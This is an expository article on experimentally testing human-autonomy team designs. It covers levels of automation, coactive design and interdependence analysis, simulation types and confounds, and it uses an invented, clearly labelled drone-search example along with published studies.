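# Testing human-autonomy teaming designs before fielding: experiments and simulation

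## Human-autonomy teams and the reasons to test them before use

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that acts partly on its own, each depending on the other to reach a shared goal. Examples include a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft flying together, or a dispatcher and software that reassigns ambulances during a shift. Researchers also use the terms human-agent, human-AI and human-machine teaming, mostly to mean the same thing. A team's design specifies which parts of the job the machine will do, when it may act without asking, and what the person will see of its activity. Experiments and simulations can show how well a design performs before the team starts work, when changing the design costs less.

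Researchers disagree about how much a machine must do to count as a team member. The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, which collected 76 empirical articles, counts a machine if it has some self-direction and its own role or set of tasks. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in a separate review also titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, require more. The machine must communicate, have the authority to act, make its intentions understandable, share with the person an understanding of the task and of who does what, and depend on the person as the person depends on it. An autopilot falls short because it simply follows the heading the pilot sets. The looser definition works better for testers, because a test should find out whether a machine makes its intentions understandable, not require this from the start.

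People and machines are teamed because their strengths are complementary. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), machines compute fast and recognise patterns in large amounts of data, while people supply context, ethical judgment and adaptive reasoning under uncertainty. A team should therefore perform better than either alone, but sometimes it does not. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people worked with a computer on a fast-changing control task, and performance was worse when the person and computer generated the options together than when either generated them alone.

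### Why a test of the machine alone falls short

Engineers already have careful ways to test autonomous machines without human teammates. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of test stages for spacecraft. The software first controls a simulated craft, then runs on the real flight processor, then drives physical sensors and actuators, then steers laboratory robots that mimic motion in space, and finally flies. At every stage, its decisions change the situation it faces next, so the test covers behaviour over time. But the tests cover only reasoning and acting, and Hobbs and colleagues leave collaboration and interaction to future work. That is reasonable for a controller that keeps a satellite pointed the right way, but it would be a large omission for a drone that shares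 a search with a person.

Testing a machine alone doesn't show how people will respond to it. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which a planning program proposed new routes for an uncrewed aircraft. Participants complied twice as often when they could see the reason for the change, an effect that scoring the routes could not have revealed.

Automation also changes what people do and does not merely replace it, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) warn in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator. Operators usually remain responsible for abnormal conditions, but those who rarely handle the process get little practice for them. This leads to the hypothesis of a routine-failure trade-off, in which more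 automation helps when it works but hurts more when it fails.

A test that includes people can still mislead if it measures only their opinions. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) discuss a trial in which a language model advised health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their test orders and diagnoses, and they rated the notes written with the model's help more favourably, but they did not get better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. Raman and colleagues conclude that some of a benchmark's assumptions concern what people do with a model's output, and that no improvement to the benchmark can check those assumptions.

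Machine-only tests are still necessary. A drone that cannot hold its altitude will fail with any operator, and it is cheaper to discover that without one. Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the best-known scale of automation, came to doubt that theory could replace tests that include people. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes his view that designing large human-automation systems will remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". If he is right, it makes sense to do the trial and error in a simulator.

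### An illustrative case: one operator and four search drones

The following case and its numbers are invented. One operator at a ground station runs four drones searching for a missing walker. A map divides the ground into areas. Each drone flies itself and carries a camera, and image software marks possible sightings for the operator to check.

The project has two candidate designs. In the first, the operator chooses each drone's next area. In the second, the drones choose, and the operator can call any of them back. Either design can come with or without an intent display, which makes four versions to compare. The display shows each drone's planned next area, route, and expected finish time. An entry might resemble an example of stated intent from Lyons and colleagues: "I plan to complete the tasks in area 3".

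### Three approaches to the design

The oldest of the three approaches concerns how much the machine should do. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and set out ten levels of automation. A level of automation is the share of a function that the machine performs without the person. The table shows four of the ten levels, in the condensed wording that later authors use, and its right-hand column applies them to the invented drones.

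| Level | Who does what | Choosing a drone's next area (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no help | The operator studies the map and picks an area |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drone proposes area 3 and waits for a yes |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The drone leaves for area 3 and reports it |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person | The drone searches where it likes and reports nothing |

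Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale for a single decision step. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts that other researchers applied it to whole systems, and that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people took it. Johnson and colleagues also object that the levels mix the task with the teamwork around it. For example, removing the intent display from the design in which the drones choose would leave their choices unchanged, but would move the design from about level 7 towards level 10 because the operator would receive less information. A tester who recorded only the level could not tell whether a drop in performance came from the drones' choices or from the operator's lack of information.

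Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by splitting the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In both drone designs the machine does most of the gathering (the cameras) and the carrying out (the flying), and it shares the analysis with the operator. The designs differ at the third stage, choosing an action. Researchers combine stage and level into a ranking called the degree of automation. A design ranks higher if the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later one. The ranking can't order two designs when one automates more of the analysis and the other more of the choosing, because there is no common unit for comparing the two.

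In the second approach, mixed initiative, either the person or the machine can start an action or change who is in control. Under human initiative, only the person can change who is in control. Plain cruise control is an example of human initiative, because it takes over the speed when the driver switches it on and gives it back when the driver brakes. Automatic emergency braking makes the arrangement mixed, because the car can apply the brakes without waiting for the driver. Johnson and colleagues quote an older definition in which each party contributes "what it does best", but that is an aspiration and gives a tester little to work with. Defining initiative by who may change control, and when, is more useful because a tester can write those rules down and vary them. The drone search runs on human initiative if only the operator can hand the choice of areas to the drones and take it back,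 and becomes mixed if a drone can return the choice when it cannot rank the remaining areas.

The third approach, coactive design, starts from how team members depend on each other and fits the machine's autonomy to those dependencies. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, point out that meeting one dependency tends to create another. A blind person needs a guide dog to get around, and then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, drones that choose their own areas save the operator a chore, but the operator then needs to know where they are headed. Some dependencies are strict, meaning the job cannot proceed without help. Others are optional, such as giving a warning or telling a teammate that one is running late, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that these separate great teams from good ones.

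From the dependencies come three requirements:

- Observability: each member can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each member's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability: each member can influence what the other does, by an order or by something milder such as a suggestion.

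The intent display supports observability and predictability, and the recall command supports directability. All three apply in both directions, so a drone may also need to register that the operator is busy with a sighting. The aim is to provide enough of each to support the dependencies the designer has chosen, since too much information can hurt as much as too little.

Johnson and colleagues presented their approach as a correction to thinking in levels, and some recent evidence tends to support them. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies and concluded that these teams do best when the design helps both sides coordinate over time, as well as dividing up functions. They did not grade the quality of the studies, so their conclusion is an interpretation of the field and not a measured effect. Researchers do not have to choose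 between the two approaches when they design a test, because the same experiment can vary both the level at which the drones choose and the information that the operator gets about their choices.

### The vocabulary of an experiment

A condition is one version of the design or situation that participants experience. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment with three conditions, in which crews of three flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft as pilot, navigator and sensor operator. In one condition all three were novices, in another an expert working for the experimenters took one of the seats, and in the last a software agent did. The manipulated variable, or factor, is what the experimenter changes on purpose, here the occupant of that seat. A measured variable is something the experimenter records, such as overall performance. Crews with the software agent matched the all-novice crews on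 overall performance, and both did worse than crews with the expert. The experimenters also measured how much information crew members volunteered to one another. Crews with the agent volunteered less, which the performance score alone would not have shown.

In a within-subjects comparison, the same people work under every condition. This cancels out differences in skill, but people learn and tire as they go. In a between-subjects comparison, each person works under only one condition, which keeps learning and fatigue from carrying over between conditions but usually requires more people. A confound is something that changes along with the manipulated variable and could explain the result equally well. If every operator tries the drones-choose design second, or if that design also gets newer image software, its better results might come from practice or from the software, and no later analysis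 can fully separate those effects from the effect of the design.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The invented figures below give the average number of minutes to find the walker.

| | Without intent display | With intent display |
|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses areas | 20 | 19 |
| Drones choose areas | 22 | 14 |

The display saves 1 minute when the operator chooses and 8 when the drones do, an interaction of 7 minutes. The faster design therefore depends on the display, because letting the drones choose adds 2 minutes without it and saves 5 with it. Averaging over the two cases gives a saving of 1.5 minutes, which is wrong for both versions the project could build.

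### Constructive, human-in-the-loop and live tests

Tests also differ in how much is real and how much is simulated. The usual scheme comes from military simulation and has three categories, which Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* describes. A live test has real people using real equipment in real places. A human-in-the-loop simulation, which the military scheme calls virtual, has real people operating simulated equipment. In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated too. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, real people may still provide inputs to a constructive simulation, but they do not determine the outcomes.

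For the drone project, a constructive simulation would replace the operator with a few rules, such as how long a person takes to check a sighting. It could run thousands of searches overnight, but it would show operators ignoring the intent display only if the programmer had written that in. The project could discover this behavior by putting real operators at a simulated ground station, where it could also give every participant the same drone failure at the same minute without damaging any equipment. Live flights add wind, poor radio links and real consequences, but they are so expensive that the project could run only a few. An exercise can also combine these methods, for example by having an operator control two real drones and two simulated ones.

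### The order of the work

A tester starts by analysing the work the team shares. Coactive design offers a table-based procedure for this called interdependence analysis, and the dependencies it identifies indicate which situations the test must contain. The tester then chooses what to vary, which can be the level of automation, whether and how the automation fails, or who may take the initiative. The next step is to choose measures of both coordination and results. Tests with simulated operators can cheaply eliminate weak designs, and real people then try the remaining ones in a simulator. For that step, the tester decides how closely the simulator must match the real task, whom to recruit, and what will stand in for any autonomy that nobody has built yet. Before the first session, the tester also decides who works under which conditions, how many people to run, and how to analyse the data.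 The decision on fielding comes last, but the standard a design has to meet should be written down before there are any results. In practice, the tester returns to earlier steps when a problem appears. For example, if the first two operators both misread the same symbol on the intent display, the tester redraws it before running a third.

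## Deriving test conditions from the work the team shares

Test conditions have to cover the points where one team member needs something from another. An analyst can find these points before the system exists by using interdependence analysis, the table-based procedure of coactive design. The analyst breaks the job into parts, rates each member's ability to do or help with each part, and works out what the members need to see, anticipate and influence. The tester then turns those needs into features to vary in the tests.

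### Breaking the job into a tree

The analysis starts with a tree, with the whole job at the top and smaller activities on the branches below. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the Florida institute where coactive design began, describes a formal version called a joint activity graph. Each activity in the graph has five components: its sub-activities, a rule for combining their results, its inputs, its outputs, and the links that carry one sub-activity's output to another's input.

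The simplest combining rules are "and", where every sub-activity must succeed, and "or", where one success is enough. If success scores 1 and failure 0, "and" takes the lowest score and "or" takes the highest. Sub-activities can also run in sequence or in parallel, and in the graph they are parallel unless something forces an order.

The invented drone search contains all four combinations. Choosing an area and then flying to it is a sequential "and". Filming the area while the software looks for possible sightings is a parallel "and". The four drones' searches form a parallel "or", because the job is done when any one of them finds the walker. Sending a drone lower for another image when the operator can't make out a shape in the first is a sequential "or".

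A tester should examine the links closely, because they show who will be waiting for what. The operator cannot check a sighting until the image arrives, and the drone may be circling until the operator answers. Team members can also each do only so much at once. One operator can't check two sightings at the same time, so if two drones report within a few seconds of each other, one has to wait. A test that spaces the sightings evenly would not show how well the design copes with this.

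The graph describes the different ways a team could do the task, but not who is on the team or how they will divide the work. This makes designs easier to compare, because both drone designs fit the same graph and the tester can change who does what while keeping the task the same.

### Rating who can perform and who can help

For each activity at the bottom of the tree, the analyst lists the capacities it requires (knowledge, skills, abilities and resources) and the ways the team could do the activity. Each alternative has one performer, with the other members as possible supporters. Johnson and colleagues rate every cell with one of four colours, whose meaning depends on the kind of column.

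| Colour | In a performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Help could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | The performer needs this help |
| Red | Has no capacity | No help is possible |

A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is a yellow performer, and a person who can point out the mug is a yellow supporter. A robot that can lift up to 50 pounds is an orange performer when the load is heavier, and whoever lifts the other end is an orange supporter. Orange support is required, while yellow and green support are optional.

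Red support means the performer has to work alone. An example comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The connection delay was at least half a second, so an operator could do little to help the robot keep its balance. Johnson and colleagues, who took part, therefore put a lot of effort into making the walking software reliable.

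The designer next chooses which dependencies to support. For each one, the analyst writes down who must be able to observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom. Choosing one alternative in every row gives a workflow, a complete way for the team to do the job. A design may support several workflows, so the team has another option when one fails.

### A robot unsure whether it can pass an obstacle

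Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the derivation on a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always judge whether something in its path was passable, so it is a yellow performer for that judgment. A remote human could often judge better, which makes the human a yellow supporter.

Supporting this dependency has three requirements. The human has to see the obstacle (observability). The human's judgment has to change what the robot does (directability). The robot has to ask before it proceeds, so that the human can count on being consulted (predictability). Fong met all three with a handheld device that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question whenever the robot was uncertain. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

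Each part of this solution suggests a test condition. The basic hypothesis is that the robot will misjudge fewer obstacles with the question than without it, but will spend some time waiting. If people answer just as accurately without the picture, the picture is not helping. If the robot reports its decision only after driving on, the tester can measure how much asking first helped.

The test course also needs some obstacles that the robot confidently misidentifies, such as a rock it mistakes for tall grass. The robot asks its question only when it is uncertain, so it will never ask about these obstacles, and a course without them will make the arrangement look safer than it is.

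### From table to test conditions in the drone search

The ratings below are invented. They assume that the operator already receives video from the drones.

| Task | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a drone's next area | Yellow: knows only the map | Yellow: hears news by radio | Green: can rank the areas unaided | Green: calculates flight times faster |
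| Identify the walker in the video | Orange: marks shapes but cannot confirm them | Orange: confirms or rejects each mark | Yellow: misses things while watching four videos | Yellow: marks shapes the operator might miss |
| Fly the route | Green: holds height and avoids trees | Red: radio delay is too long | Red: has no manual controls | Red: there is no performer to support |

The top row allows four workflows, because either member can choose alone or with the other's help. The middle row allows three, because the drone can't identify the walker on its own. The bottom row allows one. Together, the rows allow 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 workflows, including the project's two candidate designs. One workflow that nobody had proposed looks promising. In it, the operator chooses the areas and the drones supply flight times.

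The bottom row needs no team test, because nobody can help the drone fly. The upper rows yield requirements. The next table, also illustrative, turns these into features for a version in which the drones choose areas and the software marks possible sightings.

| Requirement | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Observability: the operator sees where each drone will go | Intent display | No intent display |
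| Predictability: the operator has time to object | Drone gives 20 seconds' notice | Drone leaves at once |
| Directability: the operator can change the choice | Recall command | No recall command |
| Observability: the operator sees what the software marked | Marked shape with its surroundings | Marked shape alone |
| Predictability: the operator knows the drone will wait | Drone circles until the operator answers | Drone flies on |
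| Directability: the operator can ask for a better image | Closer-look command | No such command |

Unlike the other features, the fourth is "off" when the image is poorer, not missing. The drone can't confirm a sighting, so the team couldn't finish the job without an image for the operator to check, and the test would only confirm what the table already shows. Testers can remove the support for an optional dependency entirely to find out whether it was worth having, but for a required dependency it makes more sense to vary how well the design supports it.

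Six features that can each be on or off give 2⁶ = 64 versions, too many to test with people. The table helps to shorten the list before using factorial designs, which combine features systematically and are covered in a later section. The project could leave five features on and vary only the intent display, which might not be worth the screen space it takes up.

From the table, a tester can also predict when the display should help and why. The display should shorten the search when the drones choose where to go, because the operator can catch a poor choice before a drone wastes a flight on it, but it should matter little when the operator chooses and already knows where the drones are going. The invented search times given earlier fit this pattern, with the display saving 8 minutes when the drones choose and 1 minute when the operator does. A tester can check the explanation by counting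 the poor choices operators catch. If the display shortens the search without raising that count, something else must be producing the benefit.

Finally, the ratings indicate which events the test must include. The operator can improve on a drone's choice by using news that arrives by radio, such as a sighting of the walker heading for the river. If no such news arrives during the test, the operator has little reason to use the recall command, and the command will look useless in the results.

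Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, also turned dependencies into conditions, but they did so by changing what the team members could do. Each of their 80 participants worked with a software agent called RescueBot on a simulated search and rescue task, under one of four conditions:

- Complete independence: the person and RescueBot could each clear every obstacle and rescue every victim alone.
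- Complementary independence: only RescueBot could clear obstacles, and only the person could rescue victims.
- Optional interdependence: each could do everything alone, but working together was four times faster.
- Required interdependence: they had to do everything together.

RescueBot otherwise behaved the same way in all four conditions. It advised participants three times on whether to shelter from rain, and its second piece of advice was wrong. In the two conditions with joint work, trust did not return to its original level after the error. But trust tracked RescueBot's actual trustworthiness most closely in those conditions, so the lower trust was not necessarily bad.

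The experiment shows that a tester can manipulate dependencies cleanly in a simulator, but the optional condition made joint work both possible and faster than working alone. A difference from the complete independence condition could therefore come from the cooperation or from the speed. Making joint work and solo work equally fast would separate the two, but it would also remove the reason to cooperate.

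### Levels of automation as an alternative starting point

For the same job, a designer who allocates functions by level of automation might instead have the drones choose the next area at level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the person, and test that against a lower level. This approach produces test conditions quickly, but it would not lead the tester to consider the radio message about the river, because a level of automation doesn't specify what the operator knows that the drone doesn't.

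The industrial engineer David Kaber defended levels of automation in a 2018 paper that opened a journal's special issue on them. EE World lists some of the criticisms he took up, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Kaber acknowledged that experiments on levels had given conflicting results. He still considered levels useful and the best thing researchers had to offer designers, who should not discard them without a replacement. His remedy was to add detail, and in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019) he repeated that researchers need to describe how people respond to different levels before they can build detailed frameworks for design.

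Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help, because they suspect the concept itself is faulty. They point to a meta-analysis of 18 studies, only four of which used participants other than students. In those four and in their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, they found little evidence that the level of automation predicts performance, workload or situation awareness in complex work.

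They also report that some practitioners tried levels and gave them up. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy, then revised them because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

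This is a strong case against using levels to predict how a design will perform, but a weaker one against using them to describe a test condition, since "the drone proposes and waits for approval" is a clear instruction to a programmer. Kaber's point about the lack of a replacement also has some merit, because interdependence analysis doesn't predict search times either. It produces hypotheses that someone still has to test. Jamieson and Skraaning warn against fixing on any single idea, including teamwork, so a tester can reasonably use both the table and the levels.

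### How well the method works

The ratings are the weakest part of the method because, before a system exists, they are mostly someone's opinion, and they change as the design does. When Johnson and colleagues analyzed the task of picking up a hose in the robotics challenge, they rated the operator as able to see the hose only because the team had already built a basic video interface.

The colours are also coarse. Suppose the drones make 40 area choices in a search (another invented figure). If 1 choice in 100 is poor, the operator will have to correct the drones in fewer than half of all searches. If 1 in 5 is poor, the operator will make about eight corrections per search. Both error rates would be rated yellow, but only the higher one is likely to keep the operator busy. A project team can reduce the guesswork by having several people rate the table independently and by replacing opinions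 with measurements as soon as it can, for example by running the image software on old search footage.

Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, argue that the table should cover more than capacity. Their version adds whether a team member is willing to do the task and whether outside conditions and permissions allow it. A person might be willing to carry a heavy box with a robot but prefer to carry a light one alone. This addition is useful to testers because operators may ignore help that the table marks as valuable. But it adds more ratings that are hard to make in advance. The evaluation consisted of two interviews with two people each and a focus group of five, and it did not measure whether teams designed this way perform better.

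The best-known evidence for the original method comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Their robots had to cross difficult ground, connect a hose and turn on a valve, and drive a car. The organisers set five variations of each task and kept them secret until the event. The team that used coactive design won with 52 points out of a possible 60, and the runner-up scored 39. Both robots fell 12 times, and Johnson and colleagues credit the win to their team's ability to recover when something went wrong.

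They may be right, but the competition compared whole entries. The teams differed in their programmers, operators and walking software as well as their design method, so the scores can't isolate the method's effect. The winning team also included people who had developed the method. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method.

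The team's account of how it automated the hose task is more useful to a tester than the ranking. At first the robot played back a recorded sequence of movements from start to finish. This often failed because the robot could not verify its grasp and the operator had no chance to do so. The team then showed the operator each step in advance, but the operator still had to abandon the attempt if a step was bad. In the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 of these sequences during the five hose runs, and half ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the team recovered each time.

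This is better evidence for the method than the final score is, because the table had listed the robot as unable to verify its grasp, and the full automation broke down at that step. But the team never ran the competition tasks with the operator's controls switched off, so nobody knows how many points those controls added. Johnson and colleagues had earlier run a controlled experiment, Blocks World for Teams, but it compared degrees of automation, not design methods.

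Later work has mostly applied or extended the method. Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, used the tables to derive requirements for a team of Marines with air and ground robots, but did not run an experiment. The 2022 work on joint activity graphs included a demonstration in which uncrewed air and ground vehicles played capture-the-flag and adapted when the situation changed. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) used coactive design for the interfaces through which expert operators build and supervise a robot's behaviour. This continued use suggests that engineers find the method useful, but none of these projects compared it with another way of designing the same system.

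IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, object that interdependence analysis does not model the work of coordinating, such as checking on a robot or redirecting it, and that it scales poorly to teams with many people and machines. They also criticise static design diagrams because the demands of coordination rise and fall during a job. Their alternative represents the work as a network and simulates how those demands change. They present it as a way to explore early designs, not to validate them, and demonstrate it on one disaster robotics case. A tester who keeps the simpler table can partly address the objection by adding busy periods to the test, such as three sightings within a minute.

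To test interdependence analysis directly, researchers would give several design groups the same brief and teach the method to half of them. The same pool of operators would then try all the resulting systems. This would be expensive, because each group would have to build a working system, and it would take many groups to separate the method's effect from the designers' talent.

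## Comparing levels of automation

To find out how much of a function a machine should perform, a tester builds several versions of a system that differ, as far as possible, only in how much of the function the machine performs. This is difficult because automating a function usually also changes what appears on the screen, what the person has to learn and how good the decisions are, and any of these could confound the comparison.

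### Putting the conditions in order

To claim that "more automation" had some effect, a tester needs conditions with a clear order from less to more. To rank them, the tester writes down how much the machine does at each of the four stages. One design ranks above another if its machine does at least as much in every stage and more in at least one. The table applies this rule to four invented versions of the drone search. A 0 means the operator does the work alone, a 1 means the operator and machine share it, and a 2 means the machine does it without waiting for the operator.

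| Version (illustrative) | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses areas | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Drone proposes, operator approves | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drones choose areas | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator chooses areas, software confirms sightings | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The top three rows have a clear order because they differ only in how the choice is made. The version in the bottom row, which assumes better image software than the project has, ranks above the plain version in which the operator chooses. It can't be ranked against the version in which the drone proposes, because it automates an earlier stage more fully while the proposing drone partially automates a later one.

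Adding up the rows can't show which version is more automated, because the numbers only indicate order, and 0, 1 and 3 would serve just as well as 0, 1 and 2. Both versions total 6 with the original numbers. With 0, 1 and 3, the proposing drone scores 8 and the confirming software 9. With 0, 2 and 3, they score 10 and 9, which reverses the ranking. The tester can still run both versions and report which one finds the walker sooner, but the result is not evidence about the effect of more or less automation.

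### Choosing the baselines

A comparison should normally include a manual condition, a fully automated one and at least one in between. "Manual" refers only to the function being tested. The drones fly themselves in every condition, so in the manual baseline the operator chooses the areas without help.

Comparing the human-AI team with a manual condition shows whether the automation helps, and comparing it with a fully automated condition shows whether the person helps. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) included both conditions in a programming experiment. Each of 45 programmers did two tasks alone and two with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant also attempted similar tasks by itself. The programmers passed 18.89% of their tasks alone and 31.11% with the assistant, while the assistant alone passed 0.67%. The assistant's score is low because Luo and colleagues selected only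 tasks that AI models almost always failed. The score also applies to the models of July 2025, and Luo and colleagues point out that better models may solve such tasks unaided. A tester should therefore rerun the fully automated baseline whenever the model changes.

Testing intermediate levels of automation matters because performance may peak at one of them. Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, had 27 people, mostly novices, run a simplified nuclear plant simulator. One group's on-screen procedure only displayed instructions, another's added live plant data, and a third's could also operate the plant. Mental workload fell with each step up in automation, from 5.78 to 5.08 to 4.67 on a ten-point scale. But the group with live data and no built-in controls shut the plant down (tripped it) least often, which a comparison of the two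 extremes would have missed. The evidence is weak because each group had at most ten people and the analysis treated each person's repeated trials as independent.

An experiment on a pilot's task supports the same conclusion. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer either handled all of the targeting or left the weapon release to the pilot, who always did the tracking and monitoring by hand. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they controlled the release, although this gave them more to do.

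### What to hold constant

A comparison of automation levels should first hold the machine's competence constant. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how far it acts without the user) from its capability (how well it performs on benchmarks). A drone that proposes areas and a drone that chooses them should therefore use the same algorithm. In the manual condition, the algorithm can run without showing the operator its choices, so that the tester can later check whether it would have picked better areas than the operator did.

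Researchers who vary an AI agent's autonomy through its written instructions can easily change its competence by accident. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) compared two styles of prompt on the same 12 tasks. The high-autonomy prompts were brief and vague, and the low-autonomy ones specified file locations and data formats. The agent passed 24 of 49 checkpoints with the high-autonomy prompts and 34 with the low-autonomy ones. Close direction may have helped, but the agent may also have done better because it knew where the files were. A fairer comparison would put the same facts in both prompts and change only who makes the decisions.

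Other experiments come closer to this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines levels by the user's role, such as collaborator, and *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) used similar roles to write five system prompts for agents managing a supply chain. It varied the prompt at one tier at a time, kept the other tiers at the middle level and repeated the experiment twelve times for each tier. *Human Tool* (2026) changed only whether the agent could call on a person for help, and kept the model, its settings, the interface, the tools and the time limit the same in both conditions. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared a system that asks the user to confirm each dose it logs, one that logs the dose but offers an undo button, and one that does everything itself. It defined these systems by who starts, confirms and corrects an entry,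 not by recognition accuracy, hardware or screen layout.

Interface quality is harder to hold constant because the same screen can suit one condition and not another. The intent display matters mainly when the drones choose, so removing it from both versions would put the version where they choose at a disadvantage. No screen is neutral, so the safest course is to test each version with and without the display.

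Sometimes the interface or the available information changes along with the automation. In the nuclear experiment, the most automated procedure also had the controls embedded in its text, so their location could explain some of the difference between it and the procedure with only live data. *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had 40 pairs of students research topics with Google, with a search tool inside their chat, or with either of two AI agents. The agents reduced perceived workload, but the students wrote richer reports with the conventional tools. One of the agents couldn't search the web and answered only from what its model had learned in training, so its source of information, rather than automation, may explain some of the difference in the reports.

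The tester has to choose whether to train every group for the same amount of time or to the same level of skill. Hall and colleagues showed each group a video about its own procedure and gave everyone three minutes to practise each scenario. Equal time is fair in one sense, but people may need longer to learn a complicated design. Training everyone to the same standard better shows how a design performs once people know it. The tester should then record how long each group took, because a long training time is also a drawback of a design.

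### The Blocks World for Teams experiment

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested whether a machine that makes no mistakes can still become a worse teammate as it becomes more independent. They used Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Each team had one person and one software agent. The players could not see each other and could see only the blocks in the room they were in.

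The agent had a perfect record of where it had been and carried out every task without error. This kept its reliability from interfering with the comparison. It reported when it had completed a task and gave no other information. The four treatments differed in what the person could order it to do:

| Treatment | Orders available to the person | Decisions left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | None |
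| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | None |
| 3 | Finding a colour, or delivering one | Where to search |
| 4 | Achieving the whole goal | Where to search, and whether to look for a block or deliver one |

Levels of automation were little help in ranking treatments 1 and 2 because the agent made no decisions in either. Johnson and colleagues therefore also used neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it becomes unproductive. In each treatment, they limited participants to the listed commands so nobody could fall back on directing the agent step by step.

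The 24 participants, all students at Delft University of Technology, practised on a simpler version until they were proficient, then played once under each treatment. Johnson and colleagues expected that as autonomy rose, the agent would become less of a burden to manage but more opaque, meaning that people would find it harder to know what it was doing and would do next. They predicted that beyond some level of autonomy, the disadvantage of opacity would outweigh the benefit of the lighter burden.

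As predicted, burden fell and opacity rose as the agent became more autonomous. Participants ranked it as less demanding and gave it fewer commands, but they felt less aware of its actions. A Friedman test, which checks whether rankings differ between conditions, gave 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, both above the 7.8 needed for statistical significance.

The evidence on speed is much weaker. Average completion time fell and then rose as autonomy increased, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues suggest that the variation between runs, about 160 seconds, hid the time lost to errors, such as 30 seconds of duplicated work. They add that treatment 4 was not the fastest for 83% of participants, but that figure would be about 75% even if all four treatments were equally fast.

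The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the teams did not finish significantly faster. They entered about the same number of rooms and delivered about the same number of blocks under every treatment. The agent was idle least under treatment 4, so a tester who judged the designs by idle time would have chosen that one.

Treatment 4 also had the most coordination errors. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often than in any other treatment, and almost all the time that both players held the same colour was in treatment 4. Players lost only 10 blocks in the experiment, 5 of them in treatment 4 and 3 in treatment 1. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose treatment 3 and 17% chose treatment 4. They also preferred to play again with the treatment 3 agent, which one participant described as "automatic, but still have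 control".

The strength of the design is that the agent never made a mistake, so faulty automation cannot explain the blocking and the duplicated work. Johnson and colleagues attribute these problems to opacity, but they never varied how much information the agent shared. In treatment 4, the person also could no longer redirect the agent, and the agent chose which colour to fetch without knowing what its partner was carrying. Either change could have caused the duplicated work.

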